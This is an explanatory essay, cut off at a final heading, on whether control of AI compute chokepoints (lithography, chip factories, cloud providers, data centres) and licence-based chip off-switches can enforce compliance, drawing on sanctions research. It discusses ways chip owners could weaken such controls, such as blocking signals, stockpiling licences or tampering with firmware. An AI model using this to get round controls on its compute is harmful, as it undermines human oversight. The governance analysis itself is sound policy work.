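# Centralised off-switches and compute throttles: can control of chokepoints enforce compliance?

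## The control points in AI computing and what an off-switch does

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, measured in operations or in chips multiplied by time. The most capable systems use AI chips, which are processors built for AI calculations and housed by the tens of thousands in data centres. Governments already try to influence who gets these chips, mainly through export controls, which are laws that require official permission to send certain goods to certain countries. Some researchers and legislators want to go further and give a public authority an off-switch, meaning any way of stopping a chip, a data centre or a model from working. A throttle reduces the speed or amount of computing without stopping it.

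Centralised off-switches and compute throttles both depend on chokepoints, the places in a supply chain or network that many users rely on and few actors control. AI has several, and whoever controls one can probably stop a good deal of computing. It is harder to tell whether they can also make a company, a regional government or another state comply with their demands.

### Why compute attracts regulators

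*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for governing AI through its hardware: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip now commonly used as a yardstick, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and storage. It needs permits, a grid connection and a very large building. However, an owner could build underground, and a satellite image of a data centre does not reveal which model runs inside. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public map from a research group that follows AI hardware, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites in September 2026. An intelligence service could presumably cover more.

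Compute is excludable because whoever has a chip can stop everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network or power cable. But once someone publishes an algorithm or a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

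Chips are also easy to count and have documented specifications, but their share of the world's computing power depends on the task being measured. According to Epoch AI's figures for mid-2026, reported in the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for 50% of the world's peak computing power and about 73% of its capacity for running AI agents. A legal limit based on peak operations would therefore be an inaccurate measure of who can run the most AI.

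The fourth property, concentration, is what makes an off-switch conceivable. It varies a lot between layers of the industry.

### From the lithography machine to the chatbot

Take Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, and trace it back to the machines that make its chips possible.

The supply chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company and the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon. ASML also makes older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and more than 300 of its systems operate in China. The Dutch government decides what ASML may export. A ban on new sales works slowly because buyers can stockpile machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on servicing would work faster,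 because without ASML's maintenance the share of usable chips from a Chinese factory starts to fall within 12 to 18 months.

The next control point is the chip factory. TSMC of Taiwan held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung followed with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips and probably understate TSMC's hold on AI chipmaking. Sastry and colleagues put its share at about 90% in 2020 for the more advanced processes.

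If TSMC stopped making chips tomorrow, Claude's users would notice nothing for some time, because almost all existing chips would keep working. AI hardware generally lasts several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and chips already sold would keep arriving in data centres for a few months. The halt would slow the growth of computing capacity. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a twelve-month halt would leave the world with about 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had (1 divided by 3.3).

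AI chips have fewer designers than buyers, but no designer has a monopoly like ASML's. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Anthropic uses chips from all three, so no single designer could halt Claude by refusing to sell. A refusal would also take effect slowly, for the same reason a factory closure would, unless the designer had built a lock into the chip, which is the idea behind proposals for chip licences.

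Nvidia's position is also much weaker in China. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese designers will take nearly 90% of sales there in 2026, up from 45% in 2025. That market is constrained, however, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

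At the data centre, by contrast, a closure takes effect at once, because the owner's staff can disconnect machines that are serving users at that moment. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though the data miss some owners, so the true share may be somewhat lower. A single site can matter a great deal to one service. Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, when Anthropic had perhaps a million or more in all, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

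Electricity grids are regional, so a supplier's share of the world market means little. But the local utility or grid operator is often a site's only outside supplier, and a cut takes effect once the batteries and backup generators run out. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts by January 2026, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

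Anthropic mostly rents its compute, so cloud providers control its access to most of the hardware it uses. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26% of the cloud market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AI services make up only about a third of that market, so these shares are a rough guide at best. A provider could presumably shut a customer's account in minutes. The customer could then turn to other suppliers, and Anthropic already has several. It rents from Amazon, Google and the specialist provider CoreWeave, and in 2026 it took over an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. But spare capacity is scarce, so a company that lost its main supplier could struggle to replace it quickly. Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% this year.

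The last control point is the model operator, here Anthropic itself. This layer is starting to overlap with the cloud layer. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have both entered the top ten cloud companies. An operator can withdraw its own model faster than anyone else can, but a large model runs on many machines at once, so "there's no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). OpenAI's emergency procedure requires staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. But an operator's reach is narrow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, so orders to all five would leave most AI chips running. Such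 orders also wouldn't affect models whose weights are public, which anyone with enough chips can run.

Control points along the supply chain roughly trade reach against speed. ASML and TSMC can affect nearly everyone, but slowly, while an operator can act within the hour, but only on its own models. Data centres are the exception because control over them is both fast and concentrated, and all five of the big owners are American. The US government therefore has strong leverage over most of the world's AI compute, but very little over a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia.

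### Denying supply, shutting down and slowing down

The layers suit different kinds of control. Supply denial keeps a buyer from getting future chips or the machines for making them. A shutdown stops equipment already in use. Throttling leaves the equipment on but limits what it can do. Sastry and colleagues describe one such limit, in which chips would exchange data at full speed inside an approved group and very slowly with any chip outside it. The owner could still run many ordinary workloads but could not join thousands of chips together to train a leading model.

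Supply denial is the bluntest of these. As the Washington think tank CNAS explains in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), US officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip after export, so they apply the controls to whole countries. This lack of information also makes smuggling easier. But supply denial is technically simple. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the readiness of measures that could support a halt to AI development. They found no technological hurdle to closing chip factories in a way that rivals could verify, for example by satellite or by watching electricity use. They acknowledge that their proposed moratorium on chip production does nothing about the chips that already exist, so its value shrinks with every year of delay.

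For existing chips, Barnett and colleagues gave the same high rating to controls at the data centre, such as kill switches and limits on the connections between chips, and a low rating to mechanisms inside the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reached a similar view after reviewing 20 mechanisms, and cited an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. The remote switch inside every chip that many people picture when they hear "kill switch" is therefore mostly a plan, although data centre staff can already turn the machines off.

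### Switches and orders

Most of what people call off-switches are really orders, because that staff has to carry them out before the machine stops. A direct switch lets the authority stop the machine without anyone else having to act.

In 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML can remotely disable its EUV machines. If the sources are right, a private company holds an off-switch. The Dutch government would have to tell ASML to use it, and if the US government wanted it used, it would first have to persuade the Dutch.

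The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April 2026, shows how long such a chain can get. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, including an end to servicing. If they refused, the US Commerce Department could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that similar pressure worked in 2019, when the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute. The Dutch also restricted some DUV machines in 2023, as the US wanted, but formally rejected the MATCH Act in November 2026.

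Cost is a plausible reason for the change. ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue in China, and its finance chief warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15%. Under Chinese decrees, a foreign firm also risks severe penalties if it abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions, so ASML could break one country's law by obeying another's. These pressures affect whether the people who would have to stop the machines will do it, not whether the machines can be stopped. The bills that would let governments order an AI shutdown also depend on people being willing to carry out the order.

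### Stopping, deterring and compelling

An authority might want an off-switch to stop an activity, such as a training run, to deter actors from starting such an activity, or to compel an actor to do something unwelcome, such as admitting inspectors, handing over model weights or changing a law.

TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factory inoperable. insideHPC (2024) quotes him alongside the report on ASML's switch. His remark was meant to deter an invasion, so the threat succeeds only if it never has to be carried out. That success is hard to demonstrate, because China may have refrained from invading Taiwan for many other reasons.

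The EUV ban is the better-documented case, and it is an example of stopping rather than compelling. ASML has shipped no EUV machine to China. Chinese manufacturers turned to DUV machines, bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and now make advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times, at higher cost and with more waste. Epoch AI estimates that China has still obtained only about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States. Export controls don't fully explain that gap, but they appear to have been fairly successful at limiting supply. They have not clearly produced any concession. The Chinese government has encouraged its companies to buy domestic chips and has threatened foreign firms that comply with sanctions. The controls were meant to deny supply, and their removal was never conditional on some act by China, so they are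 weak evidence for or against the power to compel. They do show that a government can succeed in limiting another country's supply without winning concessions.

Withholding power, parts or permission can stop a machine, but its owner still has to decide whether to comply. Suppose a regulator demands that a developer let inspectors examine a new model, and cuts off the developer's compute until it agrees. The chips stop within minutes, but the inspectors still have no access. The developer must then decide whether leaving its machines idle is worse than giving in. It may hold out because it has other chips, because it expects the regulator to relent first once customers lose their service, or because it doubts that complying would restore its compute. Testing the switch would not reveal any of these reasons for holding out.

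Turning off the machines is nearly the same as enforcing compliance when the regulator only wants training to end. It works without the developer's consent, but only while the regulator can reach every machine on which the developer could start again. Demands for inspection, disclosure or a change of policy require somebody to act, and no amount of control over the hardware can substitute for that action.

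## When the threat of a cut-off produces compliance

A company or government that faces a cut-off has to weigh what it would gain and lose by holding out. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how several uncertainties combine in that choice.

Suppose an authority forbids developers to train models above a certain size without an inspection, and threatens to cut off the compute of any developer that does so. Defiance is worth B to the target. The authority detects a violation with probability p and, having detected it, carries out the cut-off with probability q. A cut-off costs the target L, but the target can find some of its compute elsewhere, and this rerouting replaces a share r of the loss. If the target simply compares expected gains with expected losses, it complies when

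p × q × (1 − r) × L > B

Let B = 100, L = 500, p = 0.8 and q = 0.5. If rerouting replaces a fifth of the loss (r = 0.2), the expected loss from defiance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 500 = 160, which exceeds B, so the target complies. If rerouting replaces three fifths (r = 0.6), the expected loss is only 80 and the target defies, even though the authority has the same switch and is equally willing to use it. The threshold is r = 0.5, where the expected loss equals B.

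The authority could try to offset rerouting by becoming more willing to carry out the cut-off. At r = 0.6, it would have to raise q from 0.5 to above 0.625. But once r reaches 0.75, even a guaranteed cut-off (q = 1) is not enough unless the authority also gets better at detecting violations.

B and L are hard to estimate in practice, partly because the loss that matters is the decision-maker's. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) argues that ruling elites can often shift the cost of sanctions onto opponents or groups without political rights, so a country could lose 500 while its leaders lose 50. He also argues that nationalism makes many states willing to endure considerable punishment rather than give up what they see as a national interest. B may therefore be modest for a company that wants to save a month by skipping an inspection, but enormous for a government that thinks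 its security depends on advanced AI.

### Closing one of three supply routes

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute, 60 from supplier A, 25 from B and 15 from C. Suppliers B and C could each double their sales to the developer. Losing A's 60 units without replacement would cost the developer 500, as before, so each missing unit costs about 8.3. With p and q unchanged, the threat works only if the cut-off would leave the developer more than 30 units short.

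| What happens | Units lost | Units replaced | Shortfall | Expected loss | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authority closes A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 67 | Defies |
| The authority closes A, and B refuses extra orders | 60 | 15 | 45 | 150 | Complies |
| The authority closes A and B | 85 | 15 | 70 | 233 | Complies |

Closing A fails even though A carries most of the traffic, because the smaller suppliers have spare capacity. The authority can succeed without also closing B if B's owner turns away extra business, which is probably easier to ask of an ally than cutting off an existing customer.

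The threat may stop working over time. If a new domestic chipmaker can supply 20 units two years later, the shortfall in the second row falls from 45 to 25, the expected loss falls to 83, and the developer defies the threat. Market shares, like those of the cloud providers, are therefore an incomplete guide to leverage. The current shortage of AI chips probably keeps r low for large developers, but the shortage may not last.

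### Weaponised interdependence

An authority would have a much easier time if all three routes ran through one place. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that the world economy contains many such places. In their theory, newcomers to a network tend to connect to whichever member already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic, and users find them hard to leave. Firms usually build hubs for efficiency or profit, but a state with authority over a hub can use it against others.

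Farrell and Newman argue that a state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect". In the compliance condition, watching raises p, and a hub that is hard to replace keeps r low.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its headquarters are near Brussels, so the United States needed European agreement to exclude a country. The European Union had the hub on its territory but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it could act only when its members agreed unanimously. To cut a country off, a state therefore needs both jurisdiction over the hub and institutions that can give the hub orders. The US government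 had jurisdiction over internet companies and used it for mass surveillance. But it had no legal machinery for making those companies cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better.

The theory fits ASML well but fits the cloud market less well, since that market has several large providers. Farrell and Newman give oil as an example of a market with too many suppliers to have a single point of control.

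Farrell and Newman argue against an older view, which they attribute to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that interdependence leaves both sides vulnerable and that lopsided networks even out as others fill the gaps. They say that hubs reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term, so the disagreement is largely about how long an advantage lasts. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, introduces a book-length debate on the theory and defines weaponized interdependence as using a network position to gain "a bargaining advantage". That claim is more modest than Farrell and Newman's, which includes the power to compel policy change, and it is easier to defend. Farrell and Newman call their two case histories a plausibility probe, and two cases are too few to establish how often a hub produces concessions.

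### Why rerouting grows with time and use

Farrell and Newman accept much of what critics say about the long run. States stay in a network only while leaving would be worse for them than staying, and each use of a chokepoint gives them a reason to reconsider. After Western threats to exclude Russia from SWIFT, Russia showed interest in other payment systems. Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". When the United States cut the Chinese firm ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chips.

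A sanctioned country can reroute much of its trade, as Russia did with crude oil after invading Ukraine in 2022. China and India took 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75% in the first quarter of 2023, according to figures quoted in the research review *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024). Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* that the 2022–2023 sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries by about 24% relative to its trade with everyone else. They also found that trading directly with China, India and Turkey had become cheaper for Russia, perhaps by enough to offset its losses, though they urge caution about these estimates.

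Targets also learn to make things for themselves. Felbermayr and colleagues report that trade sanctions on Iran raised its production in some agricultural sectors by up to 30%. Chips are much harder to make than food, so a country under a chip embargo would presumably adapt more slowly and at greater cost, as Chinese chipmakers have.

An authority can push r down again by threatening the countries and companies that help the target. BNP Paribas, a French bank, paid $8.9 billion for processing transactions that broke US sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues cite estimates that US sanctions have hurt Cuba more through their effect on its trade with third countries than through the loss of trade with the United States. But each third party has its own compliance condition, with its own B and its own ways around the threat, so the authority has to persuade each one whose cooperation it needs.

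### Credibility

The probability q is low when a cut-off would also hurt the authority, its allies or bystanders. A power company that cuts off a town over municipal debts also cuts power to residents who paid their bills, and a Dutch ban on servicing ASML's machines in China would hurt ASML. Targets know this, so they can reasonably expect the authority to hesitate.

Governments seem to avoid the most drastic measures. Complete trade embargoes affected 3% of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s but have affected less than 0.1% since 2003. Felbermayr and colleagues attribute the decline to the collateral damage such embargoes can cause. Partial trade restrictions, asset freezes and travel bans have replaced them.

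For this reason, a smaller measure can be the stronger threat. Suppose a full shutdown would harm bystanders so much that the authority has only a 20% chance of using it (q = 0.2). With p = 0.8, r = 0.2 and L = 500, the target's expected loss is 64, and it does not comply. If a throttle would cause half the loss (L = 250) but the authority would use it nine times out of ten (q = 0.9), the expected loss is 144, and the target complies. A graduated scale also lets the authority threaten a harsher measure if the first step fails.

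*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) seems to advise the opposite, that governments should impose sanctions at full strength at once because slow escalation gives the target time to find other suppliers and allies. In its data, successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.4. This is weak evidence that delay causes failure because, as the book acknowledges, governments may keep failing sanctions in place to avoid admitting defeat. *Revisiting Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Drury, 1998) reanalysed the data behind an earlier edition and found statistical problems that significantly affected that edition's recommendations. Still, the worry about time is sound, and it is compatible with using smaller measures. An authority can choose a modest throttle that it is willing to use and apply all of it on the first day. It should avoid announcing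 a series of small steps over two years, which would give the target that long to raise r.

A threat's credibility also depends on the authority's record of carrying out earlier ones. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that governments must carry out some threats against targets that will not yield, or later targets will stop believing them. By this logic, the US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026 may have made later threats to American developers more believable, whatever it achieved at the time.

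### Assurance

So far the model has assumed that a target that complies keeps its compute. Suppose instead that the authority would cut it off anyway with probability a, perhaps by mistake or because it has a new demand. Compliance then has an expected cost too, and the condition becomes

(p × q − a) × (1 − r) × L > B

With the original numbers and r = 0.2, the threat stops working once a reaches 0.15. A target that expects a one-in-six chance of being punished even if it complies would do better to defy, although it still believes the threat.

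Once sanctions are in place, the assurance is a promise to lift them. Hufbauer and colleagues write that such a promise was an important inducement for Libya's Muammar Gadhafi to hand over the suspects in the Pan Am bombing and later to give up his weapons programmes. But governments' promises to lift sanctions are often unreliable. Yalcin and colleagues find that governments repeal far fewer sanctions than they impose, and about 5% of those that began in the 1950s were still in force in 2023. The EUV export ban came with no promise of removal, so it gave the Chinese government no reason to concede anything.

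A target may also fear that one concession will lead to more demands. This could be why sanctions in Hufbauer and colleagues' data succeeded more than twice as often between friendly countries as between hostile ones. Friendly countries have more trade and aid to lose, but they also have less reason to think that conceding once will weaken them in a future conflict. An AI developer might accept one inspection from a regulator it trusts, but fight the same inspection if it expected the regulator to ask for its model weights afterwards.

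An authority that threatens to cut off compute could make its promise to restore service more credible by stating in advance exactly what the developer must do and letting an independent body confirm that the developer has done it. It would also need to restore service quickly, since a developer that expects months of appeals may give the promise little weight.

### How often economic sanctions work

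Governments have cut off compute to win concessions too rarely for anyone to calculate a success rate. Economic sanctions are the closest large body of evidence, with well over a thousand recorded cases, but researchers disagree widely about how many worked.

The best-known estimate is that sanctions succeed about a third of the time. In the 1990 edition of their study, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott examined 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and counted 40 successes, or 34%. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and on how much sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A somewhat successful result with a modest contribution from sanctions was therefore enough. In the 2007 edition, which has 174 case studies, the success rate is again about a third. Modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner,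 succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 30% for more ambitious goals.

Pape accepted only five of the 40 successes, about 4% of all the cases. He required a significant concession, a threat or sanction that came before it, and no more credible explanation. He attributed 18 outcomes to force. India, for example, had sanctioned the state of Hyderabad in 1948, but it also conquered Hyderabad in four days. Pape found no real concession in eight other cases, classed six as trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions, and judged three indeterminate.

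The estimates differ partly because Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions help, while Pape asked whether they work alone. Pape's question is closer to the one about chokepoints, because an authority that can send in the police doesn't need an off-switch. But he rechecked just the claimed successes, so his recount could only lower the success rate. Elliott challenged his coding in 1998, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The true success rate for sanctions alone is probably above 4%, but it could be well below a third.

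Both counts are also limited because they mostly cover imposed sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues explain that a target that would give in to sanctions has good reason to give in to the threat and avoid the damage. The targets that are sanctioned are therefore disproportionately the stubborn ones, and a study of imposed sanctions will make the policy look less effective than it is. The same would be true of an off-switch. If an authority never had to use the switch, that could mean that everyone complied or that nobody defied the authority in a way it could detect.

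To deal with this selection effect, *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers threats as well as imposed sanctions. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of its 1,412 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. The success rate is 27% if only full or partial concessions count as successes and unknown or pending outcomes count as failures. It is 56% if negotiated settlements also count as successes and the 388 unresolved or unknown cases are left out. Nearly half of the cases are pure trade disputes, which Pape would exclude.

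Of the 576 successes under the broader definition, 262 came before governments imposed any sanctions. Those 262 make up 46% of the cases that stopped at a threat, while the success rate where governments imposed sanctions was 37% (314 of 845). This comparison overstates how well threats work, because a threat that failed and led to sanctions counts in the second group. If every imposed sanction had begun with a threat, threats alone would have settled only 19% of all the disputes. Governments also choose whom to threaten, and presumably prefer targets they expect to yield, so even a complete record of threats would be a poor guide to how a stubborn target would respond.

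The largest collection, the Global Sanctions Data Base, covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 but leaves out threats. Its creators put the success rate at 30 to 50%, according to EXEL Magazine. The rate depends heavily on how one counts sanctions that are still in force. Among 455 cases with a human rights objective, about 40% ended in total or partial success, and another 40% or so had not ended. The success rate is about 40% if the continuing cases count as failures and about two thirds if they are excluded. The outcomes come from public documents and the sanctioning governments' announcements, and a government that wants to abandon a failed policy has an incentive to call it a success.

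None of these rates carries over directly to compute. A cloud cut-off leaves less time for rerouting than a trade embargo does, and a company under the authority's jurisdiction also risks fines and prosecution. Domestic developers would probably comply more often than sanctioned states do. For a modest demand on a friendly government, a compliance rate of a third to a half seems a reasonable starting estimate.

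The threat of a cut-off is much less likely to make a hostile state comply. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, sanctions between adversaries succeeded in nine of about 47 cases (19%), and seven of those nine also involved military force or the threat of it. Only two cases, or roughly 4%, succeeded without force or the threat of it.

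## Licences and off-switches built into AI chips

A lock inside the chip would let an authority stop it without help from data centre staff, and the lock would still work if the chip were smuggled abroad. If the chip turned itself off only when the authority sent a "stop" signal, though, the owner could block the signal by unplugging a network cable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that no signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and off the internet.

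Designers therefore reverse the default, so that the chip stops unless it keeps receiving fresh permission. A train's dead man's switch works similarly, applying the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle. An owner who blocks the authority's messages only makes the chip stop sooner. The permission is an offline licence, a signed, expiring message that the chip can check for itself without a constant connection.

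### How a licence keeps a chip running

Offline licences use public-key cryptography. The authority signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. Details vary between designs, but a typical licence works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a permanent identity number and stores the authority's public key in it.
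2. The chip generates a random number that it will use only once. The owner sends this number to the authority with the chip's identity, on a storage device if the data centre has no internet connection.
3. The authority decides whether the owner may keep using the chip. If so, it signs a licence containing the identity, the one-time number and an allowance of time or operations.
4. The chip checks the signature, the identity and the number. An old licence fails because its number is out of date, and a licence for another chip fails because the identity is wrong.
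5. The chip adds the allowance to a counter, which falls as the chip runs.
6. When the counter reaches zero, the licence has expired, and the chip stops or slows down until it gets a new one.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data transfers among the things the counter could measure. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, chose clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work, because all AI chips can count them and they closely track running time. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about eight days at 1.5 billion cycles per second. An expiry date would be simpler for the regulator, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not set back.

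An expired licence can slow a chip instead of turning it off. Ansari describes a version from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which an expired chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. Ten thousand expired chips would then do the work of 100, far too little to train a leading model. But an owner with a million chips would keep the equivalent of 10,000, still a substantial cluster. CNAS's version of the licence could either throttle the chip or turn it off.

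RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, which charged customers to unlock features already present in their server processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* reports that Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025, and says the service probably never took off. An earlier Intel scheme of the same kind failed quickly. According to TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement*, hardware buyers generally expect the purchase price to cover everything the chip can do.

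Intel's trouble was with its customers rather than its technology, so the precedent still supports the claim that chipmakers can build licences into chips. But buyers who disliked paying to unlock a feature will probably dislike a lock on the whole chip even more, so they would need a reason to accept it. CNAS suggests that the US government exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions, which would let manufacturers sell those chips to more customers.

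### How quickly a refusal takes effect

Suppose a developer has 30,000 chips with 30-day licences, and 1,000 of the licences expire each day. If the authority stops renewing licences today, half the chips will have stopped after 15 days and all of them after 30. Over that month, the developer can still do half its usual computing.

The disruption in the first days depends on what the chips are doing. A company running many copies of a model for customers would lose about 3% of its capacity each day. A training run that needs all the chips to work together would lose 1,000 of them on the first day, and the developer would probably have to keep reorganising the run as the number of chips fell.

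How long an allowance lasts also depends on what the chip counts. If the counter falls only when the chip performs operations, as in Petrie's embedded off-switch, an owner can make the allowance last longer by leaving chips idle. On the day of the refusal, the developer's chips have an average of 15 days of full-speed work left. The developer could keep a fifth of its service going for 75 days by running only a fifth of the chips at a time. Counting clock cycles mostly prevents this, because the cycles pass whenever the chip is on. Switching chips off wouldn't save the allowance either, because in Petrie's firmware design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence.

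The owner could also stockpile licences. Petrie would ideally let each chip store several, to avoid unnecessary interruptions. But if each chip held one spare 30-day licence, half the chips would still be running after 45 days, and the last would stop only after 60. To prevent this, the authority could refuse to issue a new licence until the chip provides signed evidence that it has used the old one.

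A slow stop gives the developer time to find other compute, but it also gives both sides time to negotiate before most of the damage is done. If they agree, the authority can restore service as fast as it can sign new licences, so its promise to do so should be fairly credible.

### Short licences and accidental outages

An authority can stop chips faster by issuing shorter licences. With one-day licences and no stockpiles, every chip would stop within 24 hours. But a server failure would cut off licences just as a refusal to renew them would, so any protection against accidental stops also delays a deliberate one.

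The table assumes that licences last for a set time, that renewals are spread evenly and that each renewal resets the counter to its full length. Owners can protect themselves against outages by renewing early.

| Licence length | When the owner renews | First chips stop | Half have stopped | All have stopped | Longest harmless outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | On expiry | At once | 15 days | 30 days | None |
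| 30 days | 10 days early | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| 7 days | 2 days early | 2 days | 4.5 days | 7 days | 2 days |
| 1 day | 6 hours early | 6 hours | 15 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours |

In every row, the time until the first chips stop equals the length of the longest harmless outage. If an authority wants its system to survive a ten-day failure, a refusal will have no effect for ten days.

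Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical deliveries as a backup. The licensing service would also have to handle a lot of traffic. One of his calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 locks each and two licences a day for each lock, which makes two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. A service of that size would become a chokepoint, and an attack on it could stop chips whose owners had broken no rule.

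Outages would affect owners whether or not they follow the rules, so outages give owners little reason to break the rules but do give them a reason to buy chips without locks.

The authority also has to set a licence's length before it knows how urgent the next emergency will be, because it cannot shorten licences it has already issued. A week or two seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary commercial use. Waiting for a licence to expire would be far too slow to stop a model already causing damage, so the authority would still need someone at the data centre who could turn off the machines.

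### A licence in existing firmware

The quickest way to build a licence is to use security features that chips already have. Nvidia's documentation indicates that the H100 checks for an approved signature on its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip, and prevents a return to older versions. An owner therefore could not easily replace firmware that enforces licences with firmware that doesn't. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that deployment could follow within a year of his proposal. He thought building a licence was probably simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a licence does not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

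The design needs no new hardware, so its main costs are engineering, testing and administration. It is meant to withstand thieves, smugglers and companies that would find it too expensive to tamper with thousands of chips. Petrie acknowledges that someone with physical access could defeat it, but thinks such attacks might need costly equipment and be hard to repeat reliably at scale. That may be too optimistic if the attacker is a state with its own chip industry.

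The chip could also run out of memory for recording licences. It has to keep a permanent record of used licences, and Petrie guesses that there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life needs licences that last at least 18 days on average. Each restart also forfeits the current licence, so an owner who restarted the chip every week would use up the 100 bits in less than two years. The one-time number avoids this problem because the chip can require a new licence at each start without storing a record of the old ones.

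The authority would also have to make sure that owners install firmware fixes, because an owner who never updates a chip with flawed firmware can exploit the flaw indefinitely. CNAS therefore sees expiring licences as a way to force updates as well as to stop chips.

Petrie's one-year timetable has passed. In April 2026 Ansari still listed licence-based remote disablement among the mechanisms that need research and development. The parts that haven't been built include the licensing firmware and a system for issuing licences. Petrie also wants researchers independent of the chipmakers to try to break the design, because a manufacturer may care more about keeping costs and disruptions low than about security.

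### Thousands of locks on one chip

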